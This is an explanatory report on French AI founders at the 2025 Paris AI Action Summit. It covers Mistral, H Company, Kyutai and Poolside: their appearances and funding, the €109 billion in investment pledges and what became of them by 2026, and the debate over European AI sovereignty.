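# French AI founders at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit: what they said and announced

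## Which French AI founders took part in the 2025 Paris summit, and where did they speak?

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it. It was the third in a series, after summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

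French officials held up four AI developers with a base in Paris as proof of national strength: Mistral AI, H Company, Kyutai and Poolside. Some were more visible than others that week. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, appeared on television, at the Grand Palais and on stage behind Macron. Patrick Pérez of Kyutai spoke at a scientific conference and had a slot on the summit's programme. H Company co-hosted a party. There is almost no record of Poolside's involvement beyond its name in a government press kit.

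### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The first summit, which the British held at Bletchley, focused on safety and was limited to about 100 people from 30 countries. Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli treats the change from "safety" to "action" in the title as a real shift towards adoption and investment. France's headline figure was €109 billion in promised investment. Roxanne Varza, who directs the Paris start-up campus Station F and was one of the summit's envoys, drew the same contrast a few days beforehand in *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F* (Varza, 2025). She described Bletchley as being about limiting threats, and said Paris would keep the risks on the agenda while making room for the opportunities. The French tech newsletter cafetech, by contrast, called the whole summit a vast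 operation to promote France in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*. Either way, the summit was a favourable place for French founders to promote their products.

The atmosphere had been much less friendly in the weeks before the summit. In January, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. Around the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that the start-up news site Maddyness (2025) judged to be as effective as ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost.

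Stargate put Mistral at a disadvantage in compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Its $500 billion was roughly 400 times what Mistral had ever raised, even by the French government's generous count. Mistral's pitch rested on efficiency and on open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that others can download, run and modify it, and DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, now offered both. In *La Machine #18*, a newsletter on French AI, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand summed up the argument that followed, which was whether DeepSeek might give new hope to open developers like Mistral or Mistral might be squeezed between the Americans and the Chinese. Fortune (2025) reported on 4 February that French officials were already billing the summit as a "wake-up call" for Europe, and Macron used the same words at the Grand Palais six days later.

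### The four developers in February 2025

Mistral is a venture-funded company that Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix started in 2023. All three had worked for American technology companies before returning to France, according to McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*. Mistral makes large language models, several of them with open weights, and a chatbot, Le Chat, whose mobile app it launched days before the summit. Of the four, it is the easiest to accept as French. A French press profile of 7 February, M.D.'s *Qu'est-ce que Mistral AI* (2025), which got Mensch's first name wrong, put the company's value at nearly €6 billion and noted that the general public had still not heard of it.

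H Company (often just "H") is also a private start-up. Charles Kantor was its chief executive at the time of the summit, and his co-founder Laurent Sifre had come from Google's DeepMind. H builds AI agents for businesses. An agent carries out tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. H raised $220 million in its first funding round in 2024. *After founders flee hot French AI startup* (Jones, 2025) describes this as one of the largest seed rounds in history. H's investors include Amazon, Samsung and the French luxury group LVMH.

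Unlike the others, Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory. Xavier Niel's telecoms group iliad, the shipping company CMA CGM and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, set it up in November 2023. Pérez, who runs it, had been chief scientist for AI at the car-parts maker Valeo until that year, and had earlier worked at Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria (Artefact, *Patrick Pérez*). The laboratory works mostly on speech. Its best-known system, Moshi, which eight people built in six months, holds a spoken conversation without fixed turns. In a press release of 6 February, the laboratory described its purpose as open research for the common good (Kyutai, 2025).

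Poolside has the weakest claim to be French, or at least the newest. Its founders are Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, and Eiso Kant, a serial founder of AI and software tools companies. French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* reported that they moved the headquarters to Paris after starting the company. Poolside trains models that write software and targets very large customers. At the 2024 World Policy Conference, Kant gave the example of JP Morgan, which has 50,000 software developers, and said Poolside wanted to deploy its systems securely in enterprises and governments of that kind.

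The government wanted all four on its list in large part because officials who had moved public money towards generative AI wanted credit for the sector's rapid growth. In a December 2024 review of French AI strategy, the trade publication ActuIA reported that France had only one developer of generative foundation models, LightOn, at the start of 2023. By the end of 2024, the review found, the country had more than a dozen generative AI players, including Mistral, H, Kyutai and Poolside.

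### How much money had they raised?

The official figures come from *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), the press kit that Business France, the state's investment agency, issued for the summit. It lists €1.2 billion for Mistral, €526 million for Poolside and €250 million for H. Press reports give lower figures for all three.

For Mistral, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand gave about €600 million, half the official sum, probably because they had the latest round in mind while the agency added up all of them, though neither published a breakdown. Poolside's gap is smaller than it looks because the $126 million in the French Tech Journal interview covered only the seed round. H's gap is harder to explain. At the exchange rate of February 2025, its reported $220 million round comes to about €210 million, some €40 million less than the agency's figure. The agency may have included later funding,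 converted the currency loosely, or overstated the total, which is possible because the press kit was a brochure for investors.

Business France did not state a budget for Kyutai. It included the laboratory in iliad's plan to spend more than €3 billion on AI, which also covers data centres and computing capacity, so Kyutai's budget cannot be worked out from that figure.

### The Grand Palais, 10 February

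The summit's first day was a forum for companies, researchers, governments and civil society, and the heads of state had their plenary on the second. According to the programme Maddyness published on the morning of the 10th, Pérez, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, the Stellantis chairman John Elkann and Mensch were to close that day with demonstrations, and Macron was to speak after them at 5:30 pm. H was listed among the start-ups due to show their work in the building, with no named speaker.

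The newsletter by O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand carries a photograph of Mensch speaking at the summit, which is good evidence that he appeared as planned. The caption places him on the left, so he seems to have shared the stage, but it doesn't give the day or session. Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that Elkann used the summit to announce a deal between Stellantis and Mistral, so he certainly spoke. This fits with the text of Macron's closing speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), in which he told the hall that Peugeot and Citroën, both Stellantis brands, had finalised an agreement with Mistral that day. Macron did not mention H, Kyutai or Poolside.

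The programme is the only evidence for Pérez's demonstration. He may well have given it, but no account from the hall describes it. His presentation of Hibiki, Kyutai's new translation model, is firmly documented. He gave it four days earlier at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, during the scientific conference that opened the official week.

### The Business Day at Station F, 11 February

While the heads of state met at the Grand Palais, companies and investors went to Station F, a start-up campus in a former railway hall that Niel opened in 2017. The Business Day there was an official part of the summit, with its own invitations, so remarks made on its stages count as remarks made at the summit, unlike television interviews or talks at the many independent side events that week.

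Four bodies ran the event: the public investment bank Bpifrance, the start-up association France Digitale, the digital industry's trade body Numeum, and Station F itself, with support from the economy ministry. La French Tech's official announcement, *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle*, lists the organisers' aims as showing promising uses of AI and discussing its effects on companies and jobs. They also wanted to bring in public and private funders and arrange business meetings that might lead to contracts or investment, but the announcement does not list safety as an aim.

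Vivienne Walt, who covered the summit for Fortune, reported a crowd of about 4,000 in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (2025). Her figure is preferable to the other two available, which are forecasts. France Digitale forecast more than 2,000 participants in *Business Day* (2025), and Maddyness forecast more than 6,000.

Macron came over from the Grand Palais and walked through the hall, where executives crowded around to speak to him. *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit* (Rose, 2025) reports that one told him he also needed "to bring the entire country on board". The article also includes complaints from exhibitors. Rudy Lellouche, whose video company Aive had 25 employees, said that American customers sign contracts much faster than European ones. Macron then gave a speech with a row of French founders behind him. They included Mensch and the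 heads of Pigment, Dataiku and Hugging Face, according to *The Campus*, a later essay on the campus by thomasyeddou. No account reports Mensch speaking at Station F.

The other big visitor was Sam Altman of OpenAI. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, interviewed him on stage, and he praised the country's engineers and its energy supply. The day was meant to promote French start-ups, but it made international news because of an American takeover fight. Elon Musk had just bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and the news agency AFP reported Altman's reply that the company was "not for sale" (*‘We have a mission’*, Malay Mail, 2025). Mensch had said the same about Mistral three weeks earlier in Davos (Berthelot and Lacqua, *French AI champion Mistral isn’t for sale, CEO Mensch says*, 2025).

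Someone from Mistral, H, Kyutai or Poolside may have spoken on a Business Day stage, but the available sources don't confirm it. Varza's post linked to a 17-page list of speakers, but no copy of the list has surfaced, nor has a recording of a session with anyone from the four developers. La French Tech's *Are you ready for Business Day?* includes a partial schedule with 27 companies on its panels, from LightOn to Morgan Stanley, but none of the four. That schedule covers only one government team's sessions, while French Tech Journal's *AI Summit For Action Day 2* reports four stages and several dozen panels. The Journal's report quotes a competition regulator and the head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, among others, but nobody from the four.

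The day ended with a party. Varza had advertised Station F, OpenAI, Hugging Face and H Company as co-hosts, with support from the chip maker AMD and the software company SAP. Walt confirms that the party took place and calls it a late-night rave. Co-hosting it was H's most visible role at the summit, alongside OpenAI, the American company that French officials most wanted a rival to.

The table lists the appearances by date and includes Mensch's television interview for comparison, because it is easy to mistake for a summit speech.

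| Date (February 2025) | Who | Venue | Format | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Patrick Pérez, Kyutai | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Presentation at the scientific conference | Confirmed by Kyutai the same day |
| 9 | Arthur Mensch, Mistral | TF1 television | Interview, outside the summit | Quoted by Kowatek |
| 10 | Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Grand Palais | Demonstration before Macron's speech | On the programme in Maddyness; undated photograph of him speaking at the summit in O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand |
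| 10 | Patrick Pérez, Kyutai | Grand Palais | Demonstration before Macron's speech | On the programme in Maddyness only |
| 10 | H Company, no named person | Grand Palais | Start-up showcase | On the programme in Maddyness only |
| 11 | Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Station F | On stage behind Macron, no known remarks | Described by thomasyeddou |
| 11 | Xavier Niel, backer of Kyutai | Station F | Host of the campus | Described by French Tech Journal and thomasyeddou |
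| 11 | H Company, no named person | Station F | Co-host of the evening party | Advertised by Varza; Walt describes the party |

Poolside is not in the table because no source shows that Warner or Kant was at either venue. H Company and Poolside have no known statements from the summit, so their views have to come from what they said on other occasions.

### H Company after the summit

H's views are also harder to establish because Kantor, the person one would look to for them, has left. In June 2025, four months after the party, the company replaced him with Gautier Cloix, a former director at the American data company Palantir. Three other co-founders had already left over what Jones reports as "operational differences", and by July Sifre, the chief technology officer, was the only co-founder left.

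Cloix said the departed founders had wanted to do more theoretical research. He planned to serve two or three large customers in 2025, with staff working on site as Palantir's do, and to expand in the United States later. A research-minded founder would describe a different company, so Kantor's interviews from early 2025 are evidence of what H's leadership thought at the time of the summit but a poor guide to the firm under Cloix.

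## What did they announce, and how much of it has been built?

Mistral made nearly all of the founders' announcements during the summit fortnight, including a data centre, a phone app and a string of partnerships with large companies and public bodies. Kyutai released Hibiki, which translates spoken French into spoken and written English on a phone while keeping the speaker's voice, as O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported in *La Machine #17*. There is no record of any announcements by H Company or Poolside.

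### The data centre in Essonne

On 9 February, the evening before the summit opened, Mensch told the broadcaster TF1 that Mistral would put "several billion euros" into its first data centre. He wanted to "control the whole value chain, from the computer to the software", according to AFP's *French AI startup Mistral to invest several billion in first data centre* (2025). The site would be in Essonne, just south of Paris, and he expected to train better models there within months.

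Reports of the interview give no exact sum, chip count or electrical capacity. Kowatek noted that it was unclear whether an outside partner would finance the site or Mistral would raise another round. *Mistral AI the superstar of the AI Action Summit in Paris*, an article in the German financial paper Börsen-Zeitung, mentions a French holding company as a partner but does not name it.

Fluidstack (2025), the contractor, gave some of the missing details three weeks later, on 3 March. The cloud company, which started in Oxford and already had Mistral and Poolside as customers, announced that it would build the cluster in a building owned by Eclairion, a French data-centre specialist, in the small town of Bruyères-le-Châtel. The building had 40 megawatts of power, with room to grow past 100, and would hold 18,000 AI chips (GPUs). Fluidstack promised that the first part would be working by summer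 2025. It did not disclose the price or who would pay.

### Mistral's deals

Mistral released the new version of Le Chat on 6 February, according to its website's timeline. The telecoms operator Free, part of Niel's iliad group, offered the paid version to its mobile subscribers at no extra charge. On 9 February, Macron told television viewers to download Le Chat instead of ChatGPT. The app reached the top of Apple's download chart in France, but Kowatek found it in 66th place in Germany and outside the top 100 in Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom.

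Mistral expected to earn its money from companies, though, and most of the deals that fortnight were with them. Stellantis planned to replace the owner's manual in its car app with a Mistral assistant by the end of 2025. At the summit, Mensch talked about drivers later controlling the car by voice. Mistral was also developing models with Helsing, a European defence company that works on strike drones. These models combine vision, language and action, and would probably run on the equipment itself.

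Mensch said in the TF1 interview that France Travail, the national employment agency, was already using Mistral's technology to help jobseekers find vacancies, and that Veolia was using it to run its wastewater plants more efficiently. On 11 February Orange, France's largest telecoms operator, announced joint research with Mistral on networks for AI. According to Börsen-Zeitung, Orange also wanted to sell Le Chat Pro and Codestral, Mistral's programming model, to business customers. The American equipment maker Cisco extended its partnership with Mistral to build an agent to handle renewals.

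None of the reports gives a value for any of these deals, so it is hard to tell large contracts from trials. Nicolas Dufourcq, who runs Bpifrance, an early shareholder in Mistral, said Mistral had to bring in €500 million of revenue in 2025. According to Kowatek's sources, it had made only tens of millions in 2024, so he was asking for at least fivefold growth in a year.

Mistral's 2025 revenue was €200 million, according to Futurum Group's *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*. That was two-fifths of what Dufourcq had asked for, but at least double the 2024 figure. Mensch said during 2025 that revenue had tripled since the start of the year, and The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* cites a Financial Times report of new contracts worth several hundred million dollars. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches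 Vibe, expands into industrial AI* reported that the company's revenue target for 2026 is €1 billion, which would again require fivefold growth in a year.

### What was in the €109 billion?

Macron announced the national total of €109 billion on television on the same Sunday evening as Mensch's interview, and called it the French equivalent of Stargate. Relative to the size of the two economies, the comparison was fair on paper, since the American economy is about nine times as large. But the total was a sum of pledges, meaning publicly announced investments, whether or not anyone had signed a contract, found the money or spent it.

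The main parts come from the list in Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), the ranges and sums that O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported, and the terms in Fluidstack's summit press release.

| Investor | € billion | What stood behind the figure in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 30 to 50 | A signed pledge for an AI campus, with no site yet |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | 20 | A plan up to 2030, through its data-centre company Data4 |
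| Fluidstack | 10 | A memorandum of understanding with the government |
| Iliad | 3 | The group's own plan, of which 2.5 was for data centres |
| Everyone else | 26 to 46 | Many smaller plans, including Mistral's |
| Total | 109 | |

The last row depends on how one counts the Emirates' pledge. At €50 billion, the four largest items total €83 billion and leave €26 billion. At €30 billion, they leave €46 billion. Part of the remainder appears in the list of pledges Stargardter compiled for Reuters: up to €6 billion from Digital Realty, $5 billion from Apollo, €1.2 billion from Amazon and €630 million from Equinix, a little under €13 billion in all. With the higher Emirati figure, another €13 billion is needed, which could plausibly have come from Mistral and companies such as Evroc, Sesterce and Prologis, which according to Börsen-Zeitung have plans of several billion each. With the lower figure,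 the gap is €33 billion, which is much harder to fill that way, so the government seems to have used the higher one, as Business France's list does.

Very little of this money came from the founders. Neither list includes anything from H Company, Poolside or Kyutai, although Iliad backs Kyutai. Mistral is on both lists without an amount. If "several billion" meant three billion, its share was under 3% of the total. The Emirates, Brookfield and Fluidstack, none of them French, accounted for €80 billion by the government's count, or nearly three-quarters of the total.

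The French state was not paying either. In his closing speech, published on the government information site Vie publique, Macron described the whole sum as private investment. That was a loose description, because the sum included a pledge from the Emirati state. Bpifrance separately promised €10 billion for AI by 2029, to be spent on start-ups, infrastructure, specialised chips and ordinary companies adopting AI.

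Some of the pledges were also old or uncertain. Amazon had first made its promise in May 2024, nine months before the summit. Digital Realty pledged up to €6 billion. Fluidstack had the most ambitious timetable, with a first phase of up to one gigawatt and close to 500,000 chips due to start in 2026. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces and 25 times the power of the Bruyères-le-Châtel site. But Fluidstack reported only "strong interest" from its financial partners in the €10 billion project.

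### What happened to the pledges?

In March 2026, Fluidstack dropped both its planned one-gigawatt project in Bosquel, northern France, and its part in Mistral's data centre, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). The company had found larger contracts in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic in New York and Texas. Other accounts, such as Kavanagh's *Fluidstack withdraws from France AI factory as it prioritises the US* (2026), also rely on press reports, which originated with Bloomberg. By June, the government was presenting a different developer for the same land, which supports these reports.

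That developer was the Japanese group SoftBank, one of the companies behind Stargate. It promised up to €75 billion for AI data centres across France, starting with €45 billion by 2031 for three sites in the north, including Bosquel. The announcement is in *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), the government's press kit for its annual investment summit, Choose France. SoftBank's pledge replaced a €10 billion pledge for 2026 that had failed.

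According to the same official kit, 13 companies had announced data-centre plans at the AI summit or at later French investment events, and 11 of them had secured at least one site by June 2026. That is progress, since land with a grid connection is scarce, but a company can secure a site without financing or building anything on it. The kit lists the electrical capacity that developers had secured by the end of 2025 as 6 gigawatts on one page and 15 on the next. The lower figure appears twice and is probably right.

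Brookfield raised its plan from €20 billion to €30 billion and chose sites at Cambrai and Escaudain, in northern France. Iliad's data-centre subsidiary, OpCore, plans to spend about €4 billion on the site of a former power station at Montereau, southeast of Paris, according to EDF, the state electricity company that owns the land. That project alone would cost more than everything Iliad promised in February 2025. On this evidence, both companies have chosen sites, but neither has a working data centre there yet.

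### Campus IA

The Emirati pledge became Campus IA, a far bigger project than Mistral's own. In May 2025 the Emirati investment fund MGX formed a joint venture with Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip maker Nvidia to build what they described as Europe's largest AI campus, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Their press release, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI et NVIDIA annoncent la création d’une joint-venture* (2025), schedules building work to start in the second half of 2026 and the campus to open by 2028. It lists EDF, the builder Bouygues and the grid operator RTE as partners but gives no cost or shareholdings, so it is unknown how much, if anything, Mistral is putting in.

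The partners chose Fouju, a village southeast of Paris, for the campus. In January 2026 they signed the first contract under RTE's accelerated procedure for connecting very large users to the grid. By June, Choose France was describing the campus as under construction, slightly ahead of the original schedule. By then the partners were also close to choosing a second site, which would cost about €7.5 billion, and were aiming for up to 3 gigawatts in total.

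The opening date looks optimistic. RTE's accelerated procedure takes three or four years, so a connection signed for in January 2026 would be ready in 2029 or 2030, unless work began well before the signature. The initial connection at Fouju is also only 700 megawatts, half the capacity the partners announced. Part of the campus could open earlier on a smaller supply, but reaching the full 1.4 gigawatts by 2028 would require a second connection, which the government's list of sites does not include.

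Parliament has meanwhile reduced the power of local authorities to delay such projects. A law adopted in April 2026 allows the government to class large data centres, under certain conditions, as projects of major national interest. The state can then change local planning documents itself, give a site priority for electricity and make exemptions from the rules on protected species easier to obtain. It can also issue the building permit, but only with the local authority's agreement, so a council that opposes a data centre still has an important means of stopping it.

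### Mistral's own sites

Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel is smaller than any of these projects and much further along, but it is about a year late. In September 2025, BeBeez reported that Eclairion and Scaleway, Iliad's cloud subsidiary, would bring the first 18,000 chips online before the end of the year. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips of a newer type, which would bring the site to 44 megawatts, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026).

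Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* noted that this was the first time Mistral had taken on debt for infrastructure. Of the seven banks that lent the money, six were French banks or French arms of foreign ones, and the other was the Japanese group MUFG. Bpifrance, one of the lenders, is also a Mistral shareholder and its partner in Campus IA. Mistral's law firm, Gide, added that some of the computing capacity would go to Nvidia, the seller of the chips.

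The loan only partly settles the question of financing that Mensch left open on TF1. It is well below "several billion euros", even allowing for whatever Mistral has added from its own funds and Eclairion has spent on the building. The next large sum that Mistral tied to a specific place was for Sweden rather than France. *Mistral raises $830 million to build Nvidia-powered data center* (Çelebi, 2026) mentions a February 2026 plan to spend €1.2 billion on computing capacity there.

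The French site has probably opened, but Mistral does not appear to have confirmed it. Reuters expected it to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Catenaa's *Mistral Raises $830Mn For Data Center With Nvidia Chips* (2026), while Techzine gave the second half of the year. In September, Forkast used the present tense, describing a data centre that "runs on" the 13,800 chips. Forkast also reported that a second site at Les Ulis, nearby in Essonne, would add 10 megawatts before the end of 2026.

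In August 2026 Mistral began selling capacity it had not built. Customers commit money now for the right to use Mistral's future data centres over several years, through what Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* calls European Compute Units. The company wants up to one gigawatt by 2030. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that customers sign up for around five years and cannot leave early. Mistral can show those commitments to lenders, while customers carry the risk that the data centres come late or not at all.

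The first five customers were the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc pointed out that ASML is also a large investor in Mistral, and that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated company. The same caution applies to Caisse des Dépôts, given how much the French state has invested in Mistral's success. The orders from Amadeus and Capgemini are better evidence that companies want this capacity, and so is Microsoft's contract to use part of it, which is worth several billion dollars.

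Mistral has found investors more easily than revenue. Dufourcq said in February 2025 that it could raise 2 or 3 billion euros "by snapping their fingers", and he was about right. That September, ASML led a €1.7 billion round that valued the company at €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). A year later, Samsung led a €3 billion round at a valuation of more than €21 billion. StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026) describes it as the largest share sale of its kind by a European technology company.

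Mensch said the new money would give Mistral an amount of compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have" (PYMNTS, *Mistral Raises $3.5 Billion for AI Research in Record EU Funding Round*, 2026). He did not compare it with what American companies have, and Anthropic alone had raised around $100 billion in 2026 by then. Mistral's two sites in Essonne total 54 megawatts. To reach a gigawatt by 2030, it would need more than 18 times as much.

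## What did they mean by AI sovereignty, and how independent are their companies?

AI sovereignty means a country or company can run and control the AI it depends on without another state's or firm's permission. In February 2025 Mensch argued for it mainly as a way to keep revenue in Europe, which is also why he wanted Mistral to have its own data centres.

He made the case across several statements, and the two clearest came outside the summit. On 9 February he told TF1 that Mistral wanted to control everything from the computer to the software. On 12 February, the day after the summit closed, he told Visionaries Unplugged, a separate technology conference in Paris, that Europe had to "invest in owning and operating the infrastructure" so that the money would not "just go back to the hyperscalers in the US", according to The Next Web's *Mistral CEO* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud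 companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The profit margin connects the two remarks. Mensch explained it on 12 May 2026 in sworn testimony to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. By his figures in the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion a year over five years and can bring in about 20 billion a year. That margin pays for training the next models. Electricity makes up only a tenth of the cost, so a country that supplies the power and leaves the rest to foreigners loses 90% of the value. On this view, a European developer that rents all its servers from American companies helps pay for its competitors' research, and it needs to run servers of its own. Mensch admitted that the industry had not fully reached the returns he described.

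### What others argued that week

On 9 February 2025, Macron urged people to download Mistral's Le Chat instead of ChatGPT, treating sovereignty as a matter of choosing French products. But Mensch told the deputies in 2026 that Mistral's consumer business, which includes Le Chat, was not significant.

Macron made a better argument at Station F on 11 February. He said that if the Americans and the Chinese were the only champions, Europe might have "the best rules in the world" and nothing to regulate, Rose reported. European law also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so this isn't literally true, but a government has less influence over companies that can threaten to leave. Chappaz told the same crowd that France could not leave the technology "in the hands of only a handful of countries".

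Niel was more worried about values. At Visionaries Unplugged he said he did not want children to rely on models "not created with the same rules that we have in Europe". Iliad funds Kyutai, so his remark is the closest thing to a statement from the laboratory, although he was not speaking for it. Eric Schmidt, another Kyutai backer, told the conference that Europe's problem was structural and had nothing to do with talent.

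Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, rejected the national framing. At Station F, he said founders should think "I am building a global company", not "I am building a French startup". Walt noted that Wolf had studied in France and started his company at Station F before putting its main headquarters in New York. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to a single source cited by The Information (2026). Three months earlier, Mensch had told the deputies that a founder who sells the company has, in a way, failed, and that European founders who plan to sell to Americans do real economic damage.

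In practice, Mensch is closer to Wolf than this suggests. He avoids presenting Mistral as merely a regional champion, and about 40% of its revenue comes from outside Europe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* Mensch had said in May that 75% of revenue came from Europe, which would leave 25% from elsewhere.

### How independent is Mistral?

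These speakers used "sovereignty" to mean at least four things: who owns the company, where its customers' data is stored, who controls the compute, and whether Europe can train a competitive model. Mistral does well on some of these and badly on others.

Mistral's ownership is fairly independent. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether Americans could buy the company. Mensch replied that Mistral turns down people who ask to buy it because it wants to stay independent and eventually list its shares. He said venture capital firms held less than 30% of the capital. He added that Mistral would have been delighted to take European firms, "but there weren't any", so part of the profit on the venture capital investment goes to the United States.

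That figure probably understates the American share, because it covers only venture capital firms. Rallies' *Microsoft-Backed Mistral Allocates €1.2 Billion for Swedish AI Data Center* lists Nvidia and Microsoft among Mistral's investors, alongside the American fund Andreessen Horowitz. The figure also predates the €3 billion round that Samsung led in September 2026.

How independent a customer's data is depends on how the customer uses Mistral. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, its head of public affairs, gave the deputies a strict definition of a sovereign cloud. She said the provider should be free of foreign control, not just have a legal entity loosely established in a country, and the data should never fall under American jurisdiction. She had in mind the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad.

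A bank easily meets that standard if it runs Mistral's models on its own disconnected machines, but not if it uses them through Microsoft's cloud. Customers of Mistral's own hosted service fall in between. They can now choose whether their requests run in Europe or the United States, but even with the European option, Mistral may send limited data to subcontractors outside the region, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). That exception could matter a great deal to a hospital or a defence ministry.

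### Chips, foreign money and Microsoft

Mistral depends on foreign suppliers most for compute. In his opening remarks to the deputies, Mensch said that Europe could "obviously" not compete without relying on non-European suppliers. He wants Europe to think of sovereignty as leverage rather than isolation. Europe would have nothing to bargain with if it imported all its digital services, so he wants it to make some of them and export a few.

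Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia and leaves the buildings, transformers and cooling to partners. It runs the layers from the servers up to the applications itself, roughly as Arthur Mensch had described on TF1.

Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy whose constituency is near Campus IA, asked how a project with Emirati money and an American partner could be sovereign. Mensch said Mistral's role was "very minor" and its stake tiny. The campus, which the French government presents as a flagship of national AI, would supply part of its capacity to Mistral and part to the hyperscalers whose dominance Mensch complains about. He said France has no pension funds able to spend tens of billions, and that foreign capital is acceptable when there are guarantees of control and good governance. He pointed to Bpifrance's seat on the board. He called sovereignty "a path" and said France has to start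 from the economy it has.

Mistral's independence is hardest to judge in its dealings with Microsoft. In February 2024, Microsoft gave Mistral access to its Azure cloud to develop and deploy its models, a deal that drew the attention of European regulators, according to ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. On 21 July 2026, the two companies announced that Microsoft would use some of Mistral's European computing capacity for its own AI development and cloud services. Mistral is expanding that capacity with thousands of Nvidia's latest chips, called Vera Rubin.

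Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft took no new shares as part of its agreement with Mistral. The companies called the agreement "multibillion-dollar" but did not disclose its exact value or how much computing power it covers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*.

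The deal partly meets the standard Mensch set in February 2025, because a hyperscaler is now paying a European company that owns and operates the infrastructure. But Microsoft will presumably resell much of that capacity to its own customers at a profit, and the margin on the final service was what Mensch most wanted Europe to keep. Two months before the deal, he had also warned the deputies that American companies would use up France's spare electricity within two years.

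His defence would be that Mistral needs buyers before it can build. He told the deputies that once a company knows its long-term buyers, it can borrow and build faster than its rivals, and that European demand was arriving too slowly. Microsoft gave Mistral that certainty about demand. In the announcement, he said the partnership would spread Mistral's models worldwide while keeping customers "in control of their technology" (Microsoft and Mistral). That is a fair description for customers who run the models on their own machines, but less convincing for those who use them through Azure.

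### Can Mistral train a competitive model?

Mistral can train large models without American help, apart from the chips. Mensch told the deputies that the company was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026 and training its new generation of models in France, on what he called the country's biggest computing cluster. He also said Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability.

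He gave the deputies no test results to support that, and it is easier to find flaws that are already known than to discover new ones. Nolan judged in August 2026 that Mistral's models could not compete with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or even with some Chinese models.

Mistral's own product range is further evidence of this. That month it opened its platform to other developers' models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, ServerNews reported. Mistral replied that customers can inspect and adapt a model with open weights and keep what they make with it. This is right about control, since Z.ai cannot switch off a copy running on Mistral's servers. But Mensch had warned the deputies in May that without European models, Europe would depend on choices and biases from the United States and China. A customer who picks GLM-5.2 on Mistral's platform still depends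 on choices made in China, even though the hosting is French.

### H Company and Poolside

H Company's best-documented view of sovereignty comes from Cloix, nine months after the summit. In Euronews Next's *Keeping talent is Europe’s biggest challenge in the AI race* (2025), he said a European company might take nine months to buy H's agents, while an American one could do it in three weeks. He supported sovereignty but did not want it to become protectionism, and compared a company that sells only at home to an athlete who enters the French championship but never the Olympics.

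At Station F, Lellouche had made the same complaint about slow European customers. They are a problem for any plan that relies on Europeans buying from European companies, because a start-up that needs cash will go where contracts close quickly. H has also stayed out of the most expensive competition, in large language models, where Cloix thought it very hard for Europeans to compete with the American giants. He saw more room in agents. However, he reported that about ten technical staff had left the United States or Britain for H in a single month.

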